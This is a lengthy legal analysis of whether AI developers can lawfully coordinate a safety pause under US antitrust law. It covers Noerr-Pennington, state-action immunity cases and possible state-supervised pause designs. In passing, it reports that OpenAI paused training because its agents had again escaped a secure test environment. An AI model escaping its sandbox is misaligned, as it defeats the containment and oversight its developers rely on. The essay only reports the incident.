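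A dispute over airline baggage fees shows how such a case can unfold. In October 2008 the head of AirTran told investors that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but did not want to do so while Delta, its largest competitor in Atlanta, charged nothing. Delta announced a fee within two weeks, and AirTran followed a week later. Passengers sued. A federal judge in Georgia let the case go ahead in 2010, then ruled for the airlines in 2017. The AI companies could also win and still spend years handing over internal messages about release dates and computing plans.

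### Is asking for a waiver protected?

Companies may ask the government for laws that restrict competition, even if they ask together and for selfish reasons. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), after railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. It applied the same principle to the lobbying of executive officials in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). The resulting Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects people's right to petition the government and officials' ability to hear what the public wants.

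Amodei's request for a waiver therefore cannot be a violation in itself, and would not have been one even if all four companies had signed it. Publishing the request as an essay makes no difference, since the railroads also addressed much of their campaign to the public. The plaintiffs seem to have prepared for this defence. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports them as saying that they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their complaint is that the companies agreed to slow down without either.

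The doctrine does not protect what companies do while they wait for the government to respond. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that the boycott was a form of petitioning. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held the boycott per se illegal because the lawyers had restrained trade themselves to get a law passed. The same reasoning would apply to developers who slowed down together and said they were only trying to prompt Congress to act.

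One document can make protected requests and describe unprotected conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. The proposals are petitioning, but the steps are business conduct, which Section 1 does not cover if Anthropic took them independently.

The plaintiffs may still be able to show a jury the waiver request. In *Pennington*, the Court said that a trial judge may admit evidence of protected lobbying if it helps explain the purpose of other conduct and would not be unduly prejudicial. A judge would have good reason to be cautious about admitting the request, because if asking for permission counts as evidence of guilt, lawyers will advise their clients not to ask, and officials will hear about joint plans later or not at all.

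### Can subscribers show that they lost anything?

Section 1 forbids the agreement itself, so under the per se rule the Justice Department could win without proving that anyone had slowed down. Private plaintiffs who want damages must also prove that the violation injured them. A customer who pays the same price for a worse product can in principle meet this requirement. Meeting it is difficult for the *Buist* plaintiffs because they sued six days after Amodei published the essay.

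The invented figures from the earlier example give a rough estimate of damages. A subscriber who pays $20 a month pays about $4 for six days. If the slowdown made the service worth 10% less, the subscriber lost 40 cents. For 10 million subscribers, that comes to $4 million, or $12 million after trebling. This assumes that the service got worse as soon as the essay appeared, but a decision to train more slowly would take months to reach customers.

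Potential damages grow if the slowdown continued after the filing or began well before it. But an earlier start is hard to reconcile with the essay, in which Amodei says AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. The plaintiffs cannot easily use the essay to prove an agreement while asking the jury to disregard its account of how fast the products were improving.

Even if a model arrived late, the plaintiffs would have to show that the agreement caused the delay. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. OpenAI had that reason to pause regardless of what it had said to its rivals. The plaintiffs would also need to estimate how quickly the models would have improved without the alleged agreement. Meta is an obvious comparison because it does not want to take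 part in a joint slowdown, but its models may progress faster or slower for many unrelated reasons.

An injunction requires less proof than damages, because the plaintiffs would only have to show a real threat of future loss. A judge could then forbid the four companies from coordinating the pace of development without deciding what any subscriber had already lost. Such an order could matter more than damages to companies that hope to slow down together.

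### What the case can decide about supervised immunity

No state or federal official approved the alleged agreement or had the power to reject it. The defendants therefore cannot plausibly claim state-action immunity, and the court need not decide how much supervision would have been enough.

If the judge dismisses the case because the plaintiffs have not plausibly alleged an agreement, executives will have some assurance that they can endorse one another's essays, but no more clarity about whether they can sign an agreement to pause. A dismissal for lack of injury would settle even less, since the government could still sue, as could subscribers with better evidence of a delay. A ruling on whether the per se rule covers an agreement to improve products more slowly would help Congress most, because it would show how much a coordinated pause needs immunity. The case could easily end before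 the court reaches that question.

The plaintiffs' position does not rule out a supervised scheme. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. Giving a public official the power to reject the terms would answer part of that objection, but subscribers would still receive slower progress and would lose the right to sue over it.

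Congress could also grant immunity while the case is pending, as it did for hospitals. In 2002 a group of young doctors sued over the national system that matches medical graduates with hospital jobs, alleging that it held down their pay. A judge allowed much of the case to proceed. In 2004 Congress declared that the matching system did not violate antitrust law and applied this to pending suits. The judge then dismissed the case. The AI companies would have to persuade a less receptive government, since Fortune reports that President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation. Immunity that depends on supervision would also be harder to apply retroactively, because no official reviewed the companies' discussions when they took place.

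## When does a state's supervision make private coordination immune?

Competitors can coordinate without breaking federal antitrust law if a US state has chosen to displace competition in their market and state officials have reviewed and approved their agreement. The Supreme Court, not Congress, developed this rule over seven decades in disputes about raisins, wine, trucking, hospitals, title insurance and teeth whitening. Private parties claiming immunity usually lost. The trucking companies won, but in their case the government had conceded that the states' supervision was adequate.

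### How California restricted its raisin crop

*Parker v. Brown* (1943) concerned a plan to hold back part of California's 1940 raisin crop. Almost all the raisins Americans ate came from one growing zone in the state. A California law let growers there limit their sales to keep prices up, but only through state officials.

Ten growers could petition a state commission for a plan. The governor appointed eight of the commission's nine members, and the ninth was the state's Director of Agriculture. The commission could proceed only if it found, after a public hearing, that a plan would prevent waste without giving growers unreasonable profits. The director then chose a committee from the growers' nominees to draft the plan. After a second hearing, the commission could approve the draft or change it. The plan took effect only if 65% of the growers, owning 51% of the acreage, consented. It then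 bound every grower in the zone, and selling raisins outside the plan was a crime.

Under the 1940 plan, growers could sell only 30% of their standard raisins through ordinary channels. Half the crop went into a pool that the committee could not sell below the market price, and at least another 20% went to by-products and similar uses. Growers' prices rose from $45 a ton to $55 or more. Porter Brown, a raisin grower and packer, had already contracted to sell more than 700 tons of the crop and sued to stop the officials from enforcing the plan against him.

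The Supreme Court assumed that the growers would have violated the Sherman Act if they had set up the same scheme by private contract, and that Congress could have forbidden California to run such a scheme. But it found no sign that Congress had done so. The Act does not mention the states, and its sponsor had described it as preventing "business combinations". The states are sovereign under the Constitution, except where Congress validly limits them, so the justices refused to infer a limit on state governments that the Act did not state.

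Brown could point out that growers had proposed, drafted and voted on the plan. The Court answered that the vote was only a condition California had attached to its own regulation. The commission had adopted the plan, and the state enforced it with criminal penalties.

The Court also warned that a state cannot shield private violations of the Sherman Act simply by permitting them or calling them legal. It cited a 1904 decision in which a corporation had argued unsuccessfully that its state charter protected its monopoly. California's raisin programme clearly had enough state involvement to be immune, but the Court did not say how much was required.

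### Why the wine scheme failed

Over the next few decades the Court dealt with that question case by case. In 1975 it denied immunity to a Virginia bar association that enforced minimum fees for lawyers. Two years later it granted immunity to Arizona's restrictions on lawyers' advertising, because the state's supreme court had set the policy and re-examined it when enforcing it. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980), the Court turned these decisions into a two-part test.

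California required wine producers to set the prices at which wholesalers resold their wine to shops, either by contract or by filing a price list with the state. If a producer set no price, the wholesalers had to post one, and one wholesaler's posted price bound all the others in the same trading area. A wholesaler who charged less could be fined or lose its licence. In July 1978 the state accused Midcal, a distributor in southern California, of selling 27 cases of wine below the price on file for the Gallo winery. Midcal admitted the sales and challenged the whole scheme.

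Federal law allowed states to authorise this kind of price fixing from 1937 until 1975, when Congress withdrew the permission. After that, the scheme could survive only if it had immunity, and the Court said *Parker* immunity has two requirements. First, the restraint must be "one clearly articulated and affirmatively expressed as state policy". Second, the state itself must actively supervise the policy.

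The wine scheme met the first requirement, since the statute was clearly meant to let producers control resale prices. It failed the second because California did not set the prices, review whether they were reasonable, monitor the market or reconsider the programme. The Court said a state could not defeat the national policy of competition by casting a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price fixing.

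California collected the price lists and punished wholesalers who sold below the listed prices. But enforcing a private decision is different from reviewing it, and vigorous enforcement makes a bad decision more harmful. Under a similar California scheme for spirits, which the state's supreme court later struck down, five leading brands of gin all sold for $4.89 a bottle in July 1976.

The state could have kept control of wine prices by doing more of the work itself. Some states, such as Virginia, completely controlled liquor distribution within their borders, and the Court said the Sherman Act would not apply to such a system.

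### When has a state clearly chosen to displace competition?

The requirement of a clearly expressed policy, which lawyers call clear articulation, raised the question of whether a state had to order companies to restrain competition or could merely allow them to. The Court said in the Virginia lawyers' case that the state must compel the conduct, but it abandoned that position in *Southern Motor Carriers Rate Conference, Inc. v. United States* (1985).

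Trucking companies in North Carolina, Georgia, Tennessee and Mississippi belonged to "rate bureaus", private associations that proposed joint rates to each state's public service commission. The states allowed this but did not require it, and any company could file its own rate instead. The federal government sued, and the lower courts held that the truckers had no immunity because nobody had compelled them to cooperate.

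The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. A state can have a clear policy of allowing companies to set rates together even if it leaves each of them free to decline. Joint proposals were also practical because they reduced the number of filings, and some commissions said they could not do their work properly without them. By the same logic, a state could permit AI developers to pause together without ordering them to.

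The justices also confirmed that private companies, not only state officials, can claim the immunity. Otherwise an opponent could thwart any state programme by suing the participating businesses instead of the officials.

Three of the four states had statutes that expressly allowed joint rate-making. Mississippi had none, but its legislature had directed a commission to set trucking rates, and the Court thought this showed clearly enough that the state did not want rates left to competition. A statute therefore doesn't need to describe the exact conduct being challenged.

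This left open how much a court could read into a vague statute, an issue that arose with Georgia's hospital law. The 1941 law let cities and counties create public hospital authorities with 27 listed powers, including the power to acquire hospitals. One such authority owned Phoebe Putney Memorial Hospital in Albany, Georgia. In 2010 Memorial proposed buying the only other hospital in the county, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System, Inc* (2013).

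The lower courts allowed the deal. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court More Clearly Articulates the "Clearly Articulated" Prong*, they reasoned that a legislature that lets a public body buy hospitals could have "reasonably anticipated" that some purchases would reduce competition. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System* (2013). Georgia had given its hospital authorities general corporate powers, and nothing in state law suggested that they could use those powers without regard to competition. The hospital side also argued that federal courts should respect states by recognising immunity whenever a state's policy is in doubt. The Court disfavours state-action immunity, so it rejected this argument too.

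The current test is whether a loss of competition is the "inherent, logical, or ordinary result" of the power the legislature granted. If it is, the state must have foreseen and accepted the loss. Mississippi's statute met this test because a commission cannot set trucking rates without displacing price competition. Georgia's did not, because a public body, like any company, can buy a hospital without creating a monopoly.

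### Officials must have the power to review, and use it

A legislature can satisfy the clear articulation requirement by passing a law. Active supervision is harder because officials have to keep doing it. A general policy also leaves many details open, and private parties may fill them in to suit themselves. *Patrick v. Burget* (1988) shows how this can happen even where several public bodies appear to be in charge.

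Astoria, Oregon, had about 10,000 people and one hospital. Most of the hospital's medical staff belonged to a private practice, the Astoria Clinic. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon, turned down a partnership in the clinic and set up a competing practice. The clinic's doctors then sent patients to surgeons as far as 50 miles away rather than refer them to him. They refused to provide cover for his patients, then criticised him for not having adequate cover. Eventually a clinic surgeon asked the hospital to review Patrick's right to practise there. A clinic partner chaired the committee that heard the case, and its members refused to testify about whether they were biased. Patrick sued, and resigned from the hospital before the committee decided.

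A jury found that the clinic's partners had tried to destroy a competitor and awarded $650,000, which the court trebled to $1.95 million. The appeals court saw substantial evidence of bad faith but threw out the award because Oregon required hospitals to conduct such peer reviews and, the court believed, supervised them. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It held that for immunity to apply, state officials must have and use the power to review the specific private decisions that restrain competition and reject any that do not fit state policy.

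None of the three public bodies that the doctors named had done this:

- The state's Health Division could check whether a hospital had a peer-review procedure, but it could not overturn a decision.
- The Board of Medical Examiners received notice when a hospital removed a doctor. It had no power to reverse the removal.
- The state courts had never clearly said that they would hear an appeal. If they did, they would ask only whether the hospital had followed a reasonable procedure and had some evidence that the doctor endangered patients.

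The Court did not decide whether review by judges could ever be enough supervision, but it said that a court that refuses to look at the merits cannot turn a private decision into the state's decision. The doctors also warned that fear of antitrust suits would discourage honest peer review and harm patients. The Court told them to take that argument to Congress, as it had told the engineers ten years earlier.

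The decision makes it important to identify exactly what restrains competition. In Astoria, the restraint was the removal of one surgeon, so an official who had approved only the hospital's rules would not have supervised it.

### Is silence approval?

Oregon's officials lacked the power to overturn a decision, while the state officials in *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (1992) had the power but hardly used it.

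Title insurance protects a buyer if someone else turns out to have a claim to the property. Before issuing a policy, the insurer searches the public records, which is much of what the customer pays for. Large insurers set uniform search fees through rating bureaus they ran. The bureaus filed the fees with state insurance departments in Connecticut, Wisconsin, Arizona and Montana. All four states used a "negative option" system, in which a fee took effect unless the state rejected it within a set period, such as 30 days.

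The FTC accused six insurers of price fixing, and its administrative judge found that the states had barely examined the fees. In 1971 Wisconsin asked the insurers' rating bureau to justify an increase but let the new fees take effect anyway, and the bureau did not provide the justification until 1978. When the bureau requested another 11% increase in 1981, officials checked the figures for accuracy but did not ask about the insurers' expenses, although one official testified that no real review was possible without doing so. In 1983 Montana told its bureau that new fees could start at once but that the bureau would have to supply more data on profits, and the judge found no evidence that it did.

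The appeals court still granted immunity, reasoning that a state's supervision was active enough if its programme had staff, money and legal powers and showed some basic level of activity. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three because officials who could have supervised the fees had not decided anything about them. Companies claiming immunity must prove that officials took the steps needed to determine the details of the scheme. The insurers could not prove this for Wisconsin or Montana, and the Court sent the question of immunity in the other two states back for reconsideration.

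The majority did not ban negative options. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument, a justice asked the government's lawyer whether states could ever use one, and the lawyer replied that two leading antitrust scholars thought the approach could not provide adequate supervision. The majority instead noted that the trucking commissions had also let rates take effect without a decision, but had regularly ordered hearings on them. It also allowed for regulators who check a sample of prices or set a permitted rate of return, and for programmes where supervision lapses only occasionally.

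The Court stressed that it was dealing with price fixing, the most serious antitrust offence. Lighter state supervision might therefore be enough to make a milder restraint immune. Companies would be unwise to rely on this for an agreement to limit output, which courts treat almost as harshly as price fixing.

### What if the regulators are competitors?

The dentists on the board in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) thought they needed no supervisor because the board was a state agency. North Carolina law made the board responsible for regulating dentistry. Six of its eight members had to be practising dentists, elected by the state's other dentists. Dental hygienists elected the seventh member, and the governor appointed the eighth to represent consumers. No public official could remove an elected member.

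Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003, non-dentists had started offering the service for less, some of them from kiosks in shopping malls. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board's chief operations officer said it was "going forth to do battle". From 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering the non-dentists to stop, many of which warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. It also suggested that mall operators consider expelling the kiosks, and the non-dentists left the market.

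State law did not define teeth whitening as dentistry. The board could have proposed a rule that did, but an independent state commission would then have reviewed it. The board needed nobody's approval to send the letters, and state officials may not even have known about them. The board told the FTC that it was protecting the public, but the agency found extensive evidence that the newcomers' service was safe.

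The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a state board needs active supervision to be immune if a controlling number of its decision-makers are active in the market it regulates. The majority reasoned that professional standards and private interests can blend in ways that even the people concerned find hard to notice, and it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. A board of competitors therefore resembles a trade association, even if the state calls it a public agency.

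The board did not claim that anyone had supervised it, so the Court had no actual system to assess. It said that the inquiry is flexible and that a supervisor need not be involved from day to day or control every decision. What matters is whether the state's review gives "realistic assurance" that the conduct promotes state policy rather than the parties' own interests. But four things are always necessary:

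1. The supervisor must review the substance of the anticompetitive decision, and not merely the procedure that led to it.
2. The supervisor must have the power to veto or modify particular decisions so that they fit state policy.
3. The state must actually make a decision. The possibility that it might have intervened is not enough.
4. The supervisor must not be an active participant in the market.

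The first two requirements come from the Oregon doctors' case and the third from the title insurance case. The fourth, that the supervisor not be an active participant in the market, is hard to meet in any technical field because the people who best understand a decision often work for the businesses it affects. The opinion doesn't bar a supervisor from taking their advice, but someone without a stake in the market has to understand it well enough to reject it.

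### Who needs a supervisor?

Not every public body has to meet both requirements. The Court looks at how likely the decision-maker is to pursue a private interest.

| Who restrains competition | Is clear articulation required? | Is active supervision required? |
|---|---|---|
| State legislature, or state supreme court when it makes rules | No, its act is already the state's own | No |
| City or other municipality | Yes | No |
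| State agency with no private stake in the market | Yes | Probably not |
| State board controlled by market participants | Yes | Yes |
| Private companies | Yes | Yes |

The first row rests on *Hoover v. Ronwin* (1984), which treated state legislation and a state supreme court's rule-making as acts of the sovereign state. So if a legislature itself orders companies to stop selling a product, courts do not need to examine whether the decision was supervised.

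Municipalities are not sovereign, so they must show that the state wanted to displace competition, a requirement called clear articulation. In *Hallie v. Eau Claire* (1985) the Court excused them from the active supervision requirement because there is little danger that a city is taking part in private price fixing. *North Carolina Dental* recounts the Court's reasoning that cities answer to voters and govern many areas, so they are less likely to serve one trade's interests. A city might put local interests ahead of the state's, but the clear articulation requirement is meant to address that.

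*Hallie* also said that state agencies would probably not need supervision, and the dentists relied on this remark. The majority replied that the remark concerned ordinary agencies, which are more like cities than like a board of competitors.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought the case should have ended once the Court recognised that the board was a state agency. He pointed out that the raisin growers had also held decisive power, since California's plan could not take effect without their votes, and that the Court in *Parker* had never asked whether they had captured the programme. His account of the history is fair, but the growers needed the commission's approval to act, whereas the dentists sent their letters without seeking approval from anyone.

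Alito's practical objections are harder to answer. The majority did not explain what a "controlling number" is, whether a dentist who stops practising for one term still counts as active in the market, or whether the result would change if most of the board's dentists did not whiten teeth. The new test also does nothing to prevent an industry from capturing a regulator without having anyone on its board. For example, an official who has never worked in the industry but hopes to would pass the test.

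These distinctions matter because immunity is hard to remove once a body has it. In 1991 the Court heard a claim that the city of Columbia, South Carolina, had conspired with a local billboard company to keep out a rival. The Court refused to create an exception for conspiracies, reasoning that almost all regulation benefits somebody and that courts should not have to probe officials' motives. Evidence that the parties wanted to suppress competition will therefore not defeat immunity when the requirements are met, so preventing abuse depends mostly on those requirements.

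### What does supervision look like in practice?

After the dentists lost, officials in other states asked the FTC how their licensing boards could avoid antitrust liability. The agency's staff replied with guidance on 14 October 2015, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz (2015). In answer to one of Alito's questions, Mintz reports, the staff explained that market participants can control a board without being a majority, for example if they hold a veto.

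JD Supra's *FTC Provides Guidance on State Regulatory Board Antitrust Liability* reports that, according to FTC staff, the agency is more likely to find active supervision if the supervisor gathered the information needed to evaluate a decision, assessed its merits, and issued a written ruling, with reasons, that approved, rejected or changed it. Monitoring alone is not enough, and the supervisor must have full authority to disapprove the decision.

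Wisconsin's title insurance programme would have done badly by this standard. The information came seven years late, nobody examined the insurers' expenses, and the state approved the 1982 increase by saying nothing. Connecticut is a closer case. An official there testified to carefully reviewing a 20% increase in 1981 and discussing its components with the bureau, but also claimed to have no authority to question expense figures that looked high. Expenses were the most important number, so a supervisor who could not challenge them had not really assessed the merits, however diligent the review.

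Written reasons make the other two elements easier to prove. To write them, the official must state what evidence mattered and why the restraint serves state policy. A company can also show them to a court years later, when the official may have left and memories have faded.

According to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Issues State Action Guidance for State Regulatory Boards*, FTC staff repeatedly said that the outcome depends on the facts, so following the guidance does not guarantee that a court will find immunity, and departing from it does not rule immunity out. The guidance was written for licensing boards, which make fairly routine decisions about who may practise a trade, so it is a less certain guide to a one-off agreement among large companies.

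A board or company that loses immunity can still argue that it did not restrain trade unreasonably, as Manatt's *FTC Issues Guidance on Active Supervision of State Regulatory Boards* points out. But it has to defend itself like any other antitrust defendant. When the FTC issued the guidance, suits were already pending against the Texas Medical Board and North Carolina's acupuncture board.

### Whom can voters blame?

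The Court requires supervision to ensure that the restraint is the state's own, not because it expects officials to make better decisions than companies. In *Ticor* it said that this is the test, however well or badly the state regulates. The raisin programme deliberately raised the price of food, and the justices upheld it without asking whether that was wise. Californians who disliked it could vote against the people who had adopted it.

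On this view, supervision makes the state take political responsibility for displacing competition. A legislator who passes a vague law and lets an industry set its own prices can tell voters that the companies chose them, while the companies can say that the state allowed it. A regulator who has to approve the actual prices cannot easily avoid blame for them.

Many states wanted this strict approach. Wisconsin and Montana, whose own supervision was at issue in the title insurance case, joined 34 other states in opposing the broad immunity the insurers wanted. They feared that if any regulation of an industry could shield private price fixing, they could not regulate an industry without giving up competition in it. The Court agreed, noting that Michigan should be able to regulate its electricity companies without authorising a monopoly in light bulbs. California, Colorado, Nebraska and South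 Dakota took the insurers' side.

The main criticism is that courts end up judging how hard the supervisor worked. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in *Ticor*, thought judges could not decide whether a state had been active enough without deciding how well it ought to regulate. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought the result was unfair to companies. If two companies did the same thing in states with identical laws, one could be immune while the other owed treble damages because its regulator had been lazy. A company does not control its regulator and may not know how closely anyone read its filing.

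Rehnquist's objection is partly right, because asking whether officials looked at expenses does judge the quality of their work. But that question is much narrower than whether the fees were fair. Because the doctrine is concerned with the state's responsibility, immunity depends on whether an official examined and approved each restraint, even if the policy is foolish. A company that did everything the state asked can therefore still lose immunity if no official did so.

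O'Connor also argued that the test could work against reasonable proposals, since a regulator has little reason to change them and may leave little evidence of having played a substantial role. The FTC staff's advice largely solves this problem, because an official who approves a proposal unchanged can still write down what they examined and why they accepted it.

Justice Antonin Scalia voted with the majority but agreed with much of the criticism. He expected the standard to produce uncertainty and lawsuits, and expected companies to abandon some state programmes rather than take the risk. A doctor, for example, might not learn until after a trial whether the state had supervised a peer review actively enough. Scalia accepted these consequences partly because he doubted that states should be able to shield private collusion at all.

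The insurers' experience supports part of the prediction. They dismantled their rating bureaus between 1981 and 1985, after numerous private suits for treble damages and years before the Supreme Court ruled. Companies can reduce the risk by waiting for a reasoned decision before they act. But if they start while the official is still asking for information, as the insurers did in Wisconsin and Montana, they may have no immunity for that period. This is a serious problem for an AI pause meant to begin as soon as a model fails a test.

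## Could California or another state supervise an AI pause?

A US state could probably protect an AI pause from federal antitrust suits, but it would first have to pass a new law, and its approval would not bind other states. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (2026) that state governments already have the authority to let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. No official appears to have taken up the idea, and no bill to carry it out had surfaced by early December 2026. How courts would treat a state-supervised pause therefore has to be inferred from other industries.

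Suppose five developers sign an agreement under which an outside evaluator tests their models for one defined capability, such as designing and training a stronger successor without human help. If any model has it, all five stop a specified class of training runs for 90 days. A state agency must approve the test result that triggers the pause, the training runs that have to stop, and when and on what conditions they resume.

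### What can state officials see and order today?

California, New York and Illinois have laws covering the most powerful models. They deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A California law signed in September 2026 also sets up a system for certifying private bodies that check AI models. None of the main candidates would let an agency approve the five developers' agreement:

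| State law | What officials see | What officials can order | Does it authorise agreements among rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents, summaries of risks from models in use inside the company | No power to stop training; the attorney general can seek fines | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar documents and incident reports, which go to a new office in the state's financial regulator | No power to stop training; the attorney general can seek fines | No |
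| California's SB 813, signed in September 2026 | Mainly the qualifications of private verification bodies, which examine the models themselves | Certification of those bodies, which make recommendations to developers | No |

Under SB 53, large developers report safety problems to California's Office of Emergency Services (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026). So the office might learn that a model had crossed the line, but it could not order the other four developers to stop.

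SB 53 could help enforce a pause because it lets California fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework. If all five developers wrote the same 90-day promise into their frameworks, the state could fine any of them for breaking it. But if the developers had agreed with one another to make that promise, the state would be enforcing a private agreement that no official had reviewed. California's wine-pricing scheme failed to qualify for antitrust immunity for that reason.

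SB 813 comes closer to providing the technical knowledge a supervisor would need. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes a framework for certifying bodies with enough expertise to review AI models objectively and "make recommendations to address identified risks". Connecticut and Virginia have similar systems, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). One of these bodies could serve as the evaluator in the example, but not as the supervisor, because it is private and can only make recommendations, without the power to veto.

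More fundamentally, these laws do not show that a state wants less competition in AI. A developer can publish a framework, report incidents and hire a verifier without speaking to a rival. An agreement to stop training is not the ordinary result of any of those duties, so the laws would probably fail the clear articulation requirement for the same reason that Georgia's hospital law did.

California's officials are asking for stronger powers. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On 18 November, his office published its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Lawmakers have promised a package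 of bills for the next session. Anthropic wrote to Newsom in October that officials should be able to ask courts to block the release of models that pose a "serious risk" (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*).

Powers like these would apply to one company at a time. They would not authorise an agreement among five companies, but they could make one less necessary. If California could order each developer to stop, the developers would be obeying the law and would not need antitrust immunity. The state would then have to defend its order against constitutional objections that a voluntary agreement would largely avoid.

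### What do the ride-hailing cases add?

The closest recent attempts to use state-action immunity in a technology business concern Uber and Lyft drivers. The companies treat these drivers as independent contractors, and under antitrust law, contractors who jointly demand higher pay count as competing businesses fixing a price.

In 2015 Seattle passed an ordinance that let ride-hailing drivers choose a representative to bargain with the companies they drove for. A city official had to review any deal and could reject it if it did not promote safe, reliable and economical transport. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Chamber of Commerce v. Seattle* (2018) that the arrangement had no antitrust immunity.

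The city failed the clear articulation requirement because Washington's statute let cities regulate hired transport for safety and reliability but did not mention replacing competition with collective bargaining, as Mondaq's *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity* explains. SB 53 has the same gap, because California's legislature asked for safer AI without saying that rivals may jointly stop building it.

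Seattle also failed the active supervision requirement, even though its official had real veto power. The official worked for the city, and the court held that the state itself must supervise private parties that set prices. San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, therefore could not review the 90-day pause on California's behalf.

In October 2025, Governor Newsom signed AB 1340, a statewide California law that gives ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise and bargain while remaining contractors. A state agency, the Public Employment Relations Board, administers it, which avoids the objection that defeated Seattle's ordinance, which the city supervised. The legislature also made clear that it wanted drivers to bargain together.

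Mondaq argues that AB 1340 will fail because it is "merely an attempt to declare private coordination immune from federal law" and not real regulation. It bases this on the Supreme Court's warning in *Parker* against states simply authorising violations of the Sherman Act. By contrast, *A Roadmap to Sectoral Bargaining Through Parker Immunity*, by Hanley and Callaci, argues that states can use *Parker* immunity to reorganise labour markets in ways that federal labour and antitrust law do not otherwise permit.

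Mondaq is right that a declaration is not enough, but AB 1340 may still provide immunity. The trucking decision allows a state to permit joint bargaining without requiring it. Immunity depends on whether the board reviews the pay terms themselves. The drivers resemble the raisin growers if the board examines those terms and can refuse them, but they resemble the wine producers if it only certifies unions and checks that bargaining followed the proper steps. No court appears to have ruled on the question, so AI developers cannot yet point to AB 1340 as proof that the method works.

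Daniel Hanley, who co-wrote the case for drivers, is also one of the two writers who called the AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The positions are compatible because drivers have little bargaining power and leading AI developers have a great deal. But a court applying the doctrine would not consider that difference, because the merits of a state's regulation are irrelevant under the case law, as the American Antitrust Institute (2018), a research group, points out. A legislature may therefore grant immunity to weak or strong parties, and it answers to voters for that choice.

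The two ride-hailing laws give a fairly clear idea of the statute a pause would need. It would have to state that competing AI developers may agree to limit training, require a state agency to examine each agreement, and give the agency the power to change or reject it.

### Three ways to approve the same pause

If California passes such a statute and the five developers submit their agreement, whether they get immunity will depend on how the agency handles the agreement.

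#### Written approval on the merits

In the most demanding version, the developers give officials the evaluator's methods and results. The officials ask why the pause should last 90 days rather than 30, and they hear from customers and smaller AI companies. They remove a clause that would have stopped training runs too small to produce the capability, then approve the rest in writing and give their reasons. When the evaluator reports that a model has the capability, an official checks the finding before the pause binds anyone. Near the end of the 90 days, the agency reexamines the evidence and decides whether and how training may resume.

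This version would probably survive an antitrust challenge, because officials without a stake in the market have reviewed the substance, used their power to change the terms and made an actual decision. A court would ask whether the state had chosen the 90-day length, but not whether that length was right.

The immunity would cover only what the agency approved. If, on day 80 of a 90-day pause, the developers agreed among themselves to continue for another month, they would have no immunity for days 91 to 120 unless the agency approved the extension. Side agreements would also need approval. For example, if the developers' sales staff used the pause to agree that nobody would launch a new coding product, a plaintiff could sue over that agreement even though the state had approved the pause.

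The decision to restart is the easiest to neglect, because officials are likely to pay more attention when somebody discovers a dangerous capability than when five companies report that they have fixed it. A late restart harms customers just as a pause does, and a developer that has fallen behind might welcome the delay. The agency would therefore need to know why each company wanted more time.

#### Approval by silence after 30 days

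Suppose the statute lets an agreement take effect unless the agency objects within 30 days. The developers file their agreement. On day 10 an official asks for the evaluator's raw results, and the developers send a summary instead. Nobody at the agency follows up, and the agreement takes effect on day 30.

This would probably fail, because it closely resembles how Wisconsin and Montana handled title insurance fees. The agency could have rejected the pause, but nobody decided that it should go ahead. The developers could still try to prove that officials had studied the agreement and chosen not to object, but they would carry the burden of proof, and the unanswered request for raw results would count against them.

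The trucking commissions also let rates take effect without a decision, but they had a record of regular hearings. An agency that handles one AI pause in several years would have no such record.

Approval by silence is also impractical for a pause. If the 30 days run from the evaluator's finding, the developers must either keep training for a month after discovering the danger or stop together without antitrust immunity.

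#### A panel of developers

In the last version, the state creates an official AI Pause Board. The five developers each appoint one member, and the governor appoints two. The board holds hearings, gives careful written reasons, and approves the agreement by majority vote.

A state board made up of AI company employees would not provide the supervision that antitrust immunity requires, even if it gave careful reasons for its decisions. It would have the same defect as North Carolina's dental board, whose members competed in the market they regulated. Official state status would not help, because the Supreme Court declined to let a body's label settle the matter, as Volokh (2020) explains in *Antitrust Immunity, State Administrative Law, and the Nature of the State*. The AI board's conflict of interest would be even plainer, because its members would be approving their own employers' agreement.

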